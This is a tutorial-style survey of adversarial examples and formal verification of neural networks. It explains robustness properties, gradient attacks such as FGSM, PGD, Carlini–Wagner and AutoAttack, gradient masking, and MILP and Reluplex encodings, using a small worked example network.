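# Adversarial examples and formally derived counterexamples: debugging, retraining and proof of correctness in neural networks

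## Networks, properties and the inputs that break them

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and good results on further examples do not guarantee that it will behave correctly on untested inputs. Adversarial examples and counterexamples are inputs that make a network behave in a way its developers wanted to rule out. For example, an image classifier might change its label for a photograph after an alteration too slight for a person to notice, or a collision-avoidance network might give forbidden advice for a certain set of aircraft positions.

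Researchers look for inputs that break a network in two ways. A gradient-based attack starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step in directions that increase the network's error. A verifier translates the network and a precisely stated requirement into mathematical constraints, then checks whether any input breaks the requirement. Sometimes it proves that none does.

### A network and its margin

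In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output, with no loops. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies a non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

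ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Weighted sums of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear, so a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear formula plus a constant inside each one. Many verifiers depend on this piecewise linear structure.

A classifier produces one score per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. For inputs that ought to receive class c, the margin is

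h(x) = (score of class c) − (highest score of any other class).

The network classifies x correctly if the margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. Conventions differ when the margin is exactly zero, where two classes tie. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) count a tie as a pass in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. The example below follows the stricter convention and counts a tie as a failure.

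The example is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and two classes, A and B, with A the correct class for every input under consideration:

score of A = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1)

score of B = 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Score of A | Score of B | h(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
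| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | A |
| 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | 1.857 | 0.357 | 1.429 | 1.429 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | B |

Between −1 and 1, the margin has two straight pieces. Up to x = 0.5, the second hidden unit outputs zero and the margin rises as h(x) = 1 + 0.5x. Beyond 0.5, that unit becomes active and h(x) = 3 − 3.5x, so the margin falls seven times as steeply as it rose and reaches zero at x = 6/7.

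### Properties and local robustness

Nobody can write down in mathematics what it takes to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for the job in the first place. Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network correct in that full sense is unrealistic, and that developers have to settle for stating particular things it should or should not do. Each such statement is a property: for every allowed input, the output is acceptable. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of outputs. The network f satisfies the property if it maps everything in the first set into the second. A specification is a collection of properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the same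 idea as a formula with a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. It concerns a single reference input x₀, such as one photograph, and requires the network to give the correct class to everything close by:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ h(x) > 0.

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between x and x₀, and ε, the perturbation radius, is the largest change the property allows. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to a tenth of the scale from black to white. Cordeiro and colleagues also give a version without classes, which requires only that the output vector change by no more than some small δ.

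For the small network, with reference input 0 and radius ε = 1, the property requires a positive margin on the whole interval from −1 to 1. The network violates it for every x from 6/7 to 1, which is one fourteenth of the interval. It satisfies the property for any radius below 6/7, so calling the network robust means little without stating the radius.

A property can cover a whole region of inputs without a reference input at its centre. A much-used test case is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid an intruder. The networks score each possible manoeuvre and advise the one with the lowest score. One property that Albarghouthi recounts requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 for all sensor readings in which the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft itself is fast.

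### Refuting a property and proving it

A property is a claim about all allowed inputs, so its negation is a claim that some input exists. For local robustness the negation reads

there is an x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and h(x) ≤ 0.

One input is enough to show that the property fails. In the example, x = 1 lies within the radius and has a margin of −0.5, which anyone can check by running the network.

Passed tests have no comparable force. The small network passes at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, with margins of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 0.2, and the property is false all the same. A longer list would have caught this particular failure, but no finite list is long enough in general, because a ReLU network can hide a failure in any gap between test points. Three additional hidden units can compute

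b(x) = (2/w)·[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)],

a spike that rises to 2 at the point c and equals zero everywhere further than w from it. With c = −0.25 and w = 0.01, subtracting b from h leaves the margin untouched except on a strip 0.02 wide, and inside that strip h(−0.25) drops from 0.875 to −1.125. A tester with no test point in the strip gets identical results from the two networks. Those results cannot show which of the two is on the bench.

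Edsger Dijkstra said in 1972 that testing software can reveal bugs but "never" show "their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is an exaggeration, since a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. Every digital input comes from a finite set, but even the small variations of a single image are too many to test. If each pixel in a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, with 256 grey levels, can move by a tenth of the scale, even a pure black or pure white pixel has 26 permitted values, so there are more than 10^1,100 permitted pictures.

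Random sampling can estimate how common failures are, but this is weaker than proof. The small network fails on one fourteenth of the interval [−1, 1], so ten points drawn uniformly from it would all miss the failures about 48 percent of the time. When failures occupy a far smaller share of the allowed inputs, sampling can run for a very long time without finding one.

### Where the two searches come from

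In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) credit the earliest method for formally verifying neural networks to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to guarantee that a network's output would stay within fixed bounds for every possible input. They rejected exhaustive testing as untenable and sampling as only probabilistic. Their test case was a network with three hidden units that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. In the training data, this coordinate was always between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the network's predictions were supposed to stay in that range.

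The network was good by ordinary standards, with a root-mean-square error of 0.024 metres in cross-validation. The verifier nevertheless found joint angles that pushed the prediction beyond 0.55 metres in one direction or the other, some 20 centimetres outside the range the network's designers wanted. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, about 64 percent wider than the desired range.

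Adversarial examples came from a separate line of research three years later. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the common assumption that an image classifier which classifies a picture correctly will do the same for pictures almost identical to it. They used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

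Their measurements also show that random testing would have revealed little. One of their digit classifiers made no errors on its training images after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The optimiser's changes were smaller, averaging 0.058, but they made the network misclassify every image. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

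### Adversarial examples and counterexamples, falsifiers and verifiers

The two lines of work use different terms, "adversarial example" and "counterexample", for things that overlap almost entirely. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the network give the wrong output. Boetius and colleagues define a counterexample as any input in a property's input set on which the network violates the property, regardless of how the input was made.

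So an adversarial example within radius ε of its original is a counterexample to a local robustness property. The input x = 1 is both for the small network, and either an attack or a verifier could have found it. A counterexample to a property like the ACAS Xu one may not be an adversarial example, because it need not resemble any recorded input. For local robustness, the practical difference lies in the search. An attack can miss a counterexample, so finding none doesn't prove the property unless the search provably covers every allowed input.

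Tools also differ in whether they can prove that a property holds. A verifier can, and some verifiers also return a counterexample when the property is false. A falsifier, such as a gradient-based attack, can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. This distinction has little to do with which properties a tool can handle. According to its developers' description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the falsifier DNNF rewrites other kinds of property as robustness problems so that standard adversarial attacks can search for violations, but it "will not prove that a property holds".

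A verifier is sound if every "proved" answer it gives is correct, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes the usual cause of incompleteness. The verifier computes outer bounds on what the network can output, and when these are too loose to prove a true property, it answers "don't know". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the terms in nearly the same way, but also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.

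Other papers use "sound" and "complete" differently, which causes confusion. Boetius and colleagues apply both words to tools that search for counterexamples, and call such a tool complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. If a complete tool finds none, then none exists, so their completeness provides the same guarantee as soundness in a verifier. By their definitions, a gradient attack is sound but incomplete, and *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes its own falsifier the same way.

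Szász and colleagues apply the opposite label, complete but unsound, to a hypothetical attack that reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. A true property has no counterexamples, so the attack confirms every true property, which makes it complete by their definition. It is unsound because it also confirms every false property whose counterexamples it misses. The same program could receive either label, because Szász and colleagues treat a search that finds nothing as an answer and Boetius and colleagues do not.

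The difference between refuting and proving a property affects how researchers compare verifiers. In the annual VNN-COMP competition, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It scores 10 points for a correct answer in either direction and loses 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property when the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports the property as proved has no single input to show, so checking its answer independently requires a written proof and a separate program to read it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) counts only a handful of attempts to make verifiers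 produce such proofs.

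## Finding adversarial examples with gradients

A gradient-based attack searches for a failing input by optimisation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed data. The adjusted input must stay inside the region that the property allows.

The attack needs a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. One option is the margin h(x), which the attack tries to push down to zero or below. Another is the loss from training, which the attack tries to raise. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into positive numbers that add up to 1,

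p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

and the loss is L(x) = −log p_c, where c is the correct class. With only two classes, L(x) = log(1 + e^(−h(x))), so the loss rises exactly when the margin falls.

The gradient ∇L(x) contains the slope of the loss along each input coordinate. Backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients during training, finds all of these slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker can therefore find which way to change every pixel of a photograph with about as much computation as classifying it a few times. Attacks that use the network's weights in this way are called white-box attacks, while black-box attacks only submit inputs and read the outputs.

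### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

x′ = x₀ + ε·sign(∇L(x₀)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear across the allowed region, this step would reach the highest loss in the region. It does reach the highest loss for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. One such classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99 percent.

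Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.01 on average, but the total is 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If deep networks are nearly linear, one crude step of this kind should fool them as well. At ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, another misclassified 87.15 percent of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

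The attack works, but the evidence for the explanation behind it is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation by examining the linear regions that a network's function passes through along a straight line. It reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the function bends more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score of the wrong class rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line made of many short pieces with slightly different slopes still looks nearly straight.

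### Small steps and projection

A single long step relies on the slope at x₀ staying valid all the way to the edge of the region. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update from random starting points, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

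x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. When ε limits each pixel separately, the projection resets any pixel above x₀ + ε or below x₀ − ε to that limit and keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 256 per step and took ten steps for ε = 8, two more than needed to reach the edge of the region. They tested the methods on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, and the iterated version lowered it further than FGSM for every ε below 48. They also warned that neither method guarantees a misclassified image.

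The small network from the previous section, which fails between 6/7 and 1, shows how both methods can miss a failure. At the reference input 0 the margin has a slope of +0.5, so the way to lower the margin is to go left. With ε = 1, FGSM jumps straight to x = −1, where the margin is 0.5, and reports no violation. PGD gets to the same place more slowly. With α = 0.25, three runs look like this:

| Start | Path | Final margin | Result |
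|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25, −0.5, −0.75, −1 | 0.5 | no violation found |
| 0.4 | 0.15, −0.1, −0.35, −0.6, −0.85, −1 | 0.5 | no violation found |
| 0.6 | 0.85, 1 | −0.5 | violation found |

In the second and third runs, the last step overshoots the region and the projection brings the point back to the edge. A step size of 0.01 would be too small for the third run, because ten steps from 0.6 would reach only 0.7, where the margin is still 0.55.

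### Local minima and random restarts

The point x = −1 is a local minimum of the margin because no nearby allowed point has a lower margin, but the margin at x = 1 is lower. An attack that only follows the slope downward cannot get from x = −1 to x = 1, however many steps it takes, because it would first have to climb to the peak at x = 0.5.

Random restarts can find the violation. If the attack starts from a point drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], it succeeds whenever that point lies above 0.5, which happens with probability 1/4. Ten independent restarts all fail with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6 percent, so the attack finds the violation about 94 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for ten random test points without the gradient. The gradient helps because it leads to a violation from every start above 0.5, including starts where the network still gives the correct answer.

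This advantage can disappear when there are many inputs. Suppose that an attack on a network with 20 inputs succeeds only if every coordinate starts in the right quarter of its range. A random start then succeeds with probability 0.25^20, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, and the attack needs roughly 760 billion restarts for an even chance of finding the failure. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs.

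Mądry and colleagues tested whether real networks have such hidden basins by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs for any one image ended at many points far apart from one another, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist without their runs finding them. Later attacks lowered the reported accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network under attack from 47.04 to 44.04 percent, so the conjecture held up fairly well for that network. It held up much less well for networks that used other defenses.

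### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the radius and look for the worst input inside it. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t. Their attack minimises a sum of two terms,

‖δ‖² + c·f(x₀ + δ),

where δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖ is its ordinary Euclidean length, and f is a penalty for not having reached class t:

f(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t, −κ ).

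The penalty falls as the score for class t approaches the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake. The constant c weights the penalty against the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner found a good value for each image by binary search. Instead of using projection to keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimised w.

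For the small network with target class B, c = 1 and κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises x² + max(h(x), 0). Starting from 0, it moves left and stops at −0.25 without finding a failure. Starting from 0.6, it moves right and stops at 6/7, the closest input to 0 that breaks the property, whereas PGD would have continued to the edge at 1. With κ = 0.5, the Carlini–Wagner attack also goes to 1. It can get stuck in the same local minima as PGD, and Carlini and Wagner also used several random starting points. Some verifiers can find the provably smallest change that breaks the property, so we can measure how close an attack gets to it.

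The penalty uses the raw scores, also called logits, and the attack succeeds less often when softmax values replace them. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST, including one that computed the same difference between class t and its strongest rival from the softmax values. With randomly chosen target classes and the tanh formulation, the attack succeeded on 44 percent of images with the softmax values and on all of them with the logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, where replacing the logits with softmax values or cross-entropy reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 88.62 percent on one network.

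The reason is that softmax flattens out when the network is confident. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 1,000 leaves its decision unchanged for every input, but raises the margin at x = 0.6 from 0.9 to 900 and lowers the softmax value of class B to about 10^−391. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds that value to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero, so PGD with this loss does not move from a start at 0.6. The margin still has a steep slope there, so an attack on the logits is unaffected.

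### Gradients that do not lead anywhere

Researchers usually summarise an attack's results as robust accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. If the attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the input is still counted as robust, so the figure is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy and can be far too high when the attack is weak.

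Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking, in which a defence removes the gradients that attacks follow but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Distillation trains a network with its scores divided by a constant and then removes the division, which leaves the scores large and the gradient of the softmax close to zero. This reduced the success rate of the attacks then available from 95 to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

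*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of them depended on making gradients useless to attackers. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits set by the defences' designers.

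The seven defences interfered with the gradient in three ways, and each way called for a different remedy:

- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The result changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forward but substituted a smooth ramp for the jumps when computing the gradient. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30 percent, less than the 47 percent they measured for Mądry and colleagues' network without any encoding.
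- Stochastic activation pruning switches off hidden units at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Averaging ten gradients at every step was enough to bring accuracy down to zero.
- PixelDefend cleans up the image with a generative model before classifying it. The cleaning is such a long computation that gradients vanish on the way back through it. Its designers claimed 46 percent accuracy, and an attack that approximated the gradient left 9 percent.

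Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. A one-step attack may beat an iterated one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random sampling may find failures where gradients find none. A larger radius may not make the attack more successful, and an attack with no limit on its changes may still fail on some images, which should never happen. These symptoms show that the search is going wrong, but not why. In the small network, random sampling beats PGD started from 0 because of an ordinary local minimum, not because anyone has tampered with the gradients.

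### Adaptive evaluation

A defence therefore has to be tested against attacks designed to break it. Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs with full knowledge of the defence, after it has been completely specified. They pointed out that the attacker has the advantage of needing only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does.

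Adaptive evaluation soon became the standard, but researchers often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". People who evaluate their own defence also have little incentive to search hard for attacks that break it.

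### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed set that runs without any tuning, and proposed it as the minimum test for every new defence. AutoAttack addresses two weaknesses of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

With a fixed step size, PGD can go back and forth over a failure forever. Suppose it attacks the altered version of the small network, which has a hidden spike at −0.25, and starts at −0.258, just inside the narrow strip where the spike lowers the margin. The slope points right, towards the failure, but a step of 0.25 jumps over it to −0.008. There the slope points left, and the next step returns to −0.258.

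Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. In the example, which omits Auto-PGD's momentum term, five halvings reduce the step from 0.25 to about 0.008, and the search lands almost exactly on the spike, where the margin is about −1.09.

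For the loss, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio,

DLR(x) = −(z_c − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which stopped PGD on the small network, has no effect here because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The formula needs at least three classes.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two run Auto-PGD, once with cross-entropy and once with a version of the new loss that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

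Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks that do not use randomness. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

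A single attack is not enough to measure robustness. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 89.48 percent of images correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but none under Auto-PGD with the new loss. On another network, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28 percent, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44 percent. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50 percent, because some succeeded on images where others failed.

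### How researchers rank classifiers now

AutoAttack is still the default test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 186 entries in four categories on the leaderboard in July 2026. The largest category has 98 networks, the newest from 2024, and covers CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, or eight brightness levels. The ImageNet category allows changes of up to 4/255.

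Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent against attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. *Auto-ART* (2026) sampled ten networks from the same category, and the best reached 70.69 percent. Even a network near the top of this field therefore fails on more than a quarter of test images under such attacks.

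The choice of settings matters little for most of these networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100, a quarter of the test images and no FAB, and got accuracies only about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. Newer single attacks also perform about as well as the ensemble. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that divides the scores by the gap between the top two, which prevents rounding errors from distorting the gradient. It achieves results comparable to AutoAttack's in 100 steps instead of 4,900.

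The standard test can still overstate the robustness of an unfamiliar kind of defence. Yu and colleagues studied a defence that gives a network two outputs for each class, a real one and a "dummy". Training steers adversarial images of a cat, for example, towards the dummy cat class, and the finished network reports "dummy cat" as "cat". A standard attack changes the image to raise any other output above "cat", and the dummy is the easiest to raise, so the attack reaches its goal while the network still gives the right answer.

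Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores at once, so that the image has to end up in a different real class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 58.61 percent under AutoAttack to 29.52 percent under theirs. AutoAttack was optimising the wrong quantity, and someone had to understand the defence to notice. Its step sizes and gradients were fine. To guard against this kind of problem, *RobustBench* restricts which defences may enter and invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks.

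Attacks alone cannot establish how far a reported accuracy lies above the true one. Bounding that gap also requires a proven lower limit, which is available for an MNIST network in Croce and Hein's results. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96 percent at ε = 0.3, and its designers had proved that the true figure was at least 93.32 percent. The 0.64-point gap leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. For the network with dummy classes, the standard attack overestimated accuracy by at least 29 points.

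## Reading a counterexample off a verification query

A verifier can settle whether a failing input exists without trying inputs one at a time. It gives its constraints to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. If such values exist, they include a failing input.

### Negating the property

A solver looks for a single set of values, so the verifier negates the property P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) and has the solver look for an x where P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false.

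The verification query joins the limits on the input to the network's own equations and the negated requirement on the output. For the small network with reference input 0 and ε = 1, let s₁ and s₂ be the sums that enter the two hidden units, and r₁ and r₂ the values that leave them. The query is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1

s₁ = x + 1, r₁ = ReLU(s₁)

s₂ = x − 0.5, r₂ = ReLU(s₂)

h = 0.5 + 0.5r₁ − 4r₂

h ≤ 0.

Every line except the last is true whenever the network runs on an allowed input. The last line is true only if the network fails. SAT therefore means that the network violates the property, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

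Users often have to do the negation themselves. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for properties, only supports queries about whether something exists, so Cordeiro and colleagues list manual negation among its shortcomings. A user who forgot this step and wrote h > 0 in the last line would immediately get SAT for the small network, perhaps with x = 0, which would show only that the network classifies some input correctly.

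Negation also turns the requirement from an "and" into an "or". With ten classes, the correct class must score higher than all nine others, so the network fails if any one of the nine scores at least as high. A verifier can check the nine resulting inequalities together or run one query for each wrong class.

### Two ways to encode a ReLU

Solvers for linear constraints can handle the weighted sums directly. ReLU needs extra work because its graph has a bend. The simplest encoding lists the two straight pieces as separate cases:

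either s ≤ 0 and r = 0 (the unit is inactive), or s ≥ 0 and r = s (the unit is active).

Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, only linear constraints remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. The small network needs just one choice. The sum s₁ = x + 1 lies between 0 and 2 for all allowed inputs, so the first unit is always active and r₁ = x + 1. The sum s₂ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the second unit can be in either state:

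- If it is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and the margin is h = 1 + 0.5x. On the interval from −1 to 0.5 this never falls below 0.5, so h ≤ 0 is impossible.
- If it is active, x is at least 0.5 and the margin is h = 3 − 3.5x. The constraint h ≤ 0 then requires x ≥ 6/7.

The query is satisfiable, and every x from 6/7 to 1 gives a satisfying assignment. One such assignment is x = 1, s₁ = r₁ = 2, s₂ = r₂ = 0.5, h = −0.5. The counterexample is the input x = 1, from which the network computes the other values.

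The solver might return x = 6/7 instead. Methods for linear constraints tend to stop at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and the corners here are 6/7 and 1. The margin at 6/7 is exactly 0, so that input is a counterexample only because ties count as failures here, and a tiny rounding error can move it out of the region.

Listing cases takes a lot of computation when many units can be in either state, because n such units have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

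The second encoding puts both cases into one set of inequalities and leaves the choice to a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum s. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write it as

r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ s − l·(1 − d).

When d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give r = s. When d = 0, the first and third give r = 0, and the second, r ≥ s, then gives s ≤ 0. For the second unit of the small network, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the last two inequalities become r₂ ≤ 0.5d and r₂ ≤ s₂ + 1.5(1 − d). Constraints that mix real-valued and whole-number variables form a mixed-integer program, and commercial solvers for these have existed for decades.

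These solvers can also minimise a quantity. A solver minimising |x| subject to the query would return 6/7. The Carlini–Wagner attack stopped at the same input when started from 0.6, but could not show that no closer failure existed.

A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows combinations of values that the network cannot produce. Tight bounds l and u limit these combinations. With the bounds above, the relaxed query for the small network allows margins down to −0.5, which is the true minimum. Some encodings replace both bounds with one very large constant M. With M = 1,000, the relaxed query allows margins down to about −2,000 and is nearly useless for guiding the search.

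Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the bounds. They first computed rough bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. They then used slower, more precise methods only for units whose state was still unclear. On one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the bounds for all valid images instead of only those within ε of the reference image, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of search steps rose from 2 to 650.

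With these improvements, Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. That network's robust accuracy at this ε is therefore known exactly.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an earlier verifier, searches for satisfying assignments without choosing most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps the equations true, but it temporarily allows values outside their bounds. It repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable and moves it back by adjusting others. If no other variable can be adjusted to do this, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT.

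Reluplex also allows the ReLU constraint r = max(0, s) to be violated temporarily. It treats each unit's sum s and output r as separate variables and corrects violations as it runs.

In the small network, the first unit is always active, so the margin is h = 1 + 0.5x − 4r₂. Suppose the search starts at x = 0, with s₂ = −0.5, r₂ = 0 and h = 1. The margin is too high for the query, so the algorithm raises r₂ to 0.25, which brings h down to 0. Now r₂ no longer equals ReLU(s₂). To repair this, the algorithm raises s₂ to 0.25, which moves x to 0.75. The larger x also raises the margin, so r₂ has to rise to about 0.344 to keep h at 0, and it again differs from ReLU(s₂). Further repairs move x to 0.844, 0.855 and 0.857, approaching 6/7 but never reaching it.

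Katz and colleagues' program stops such a sequence by splitting the query into the two cases once it has worked on the same pair five times. If the second unit is active, r₂ = s₂ becomes an ordinary equation, and simplex finds x = 6/7 directly.

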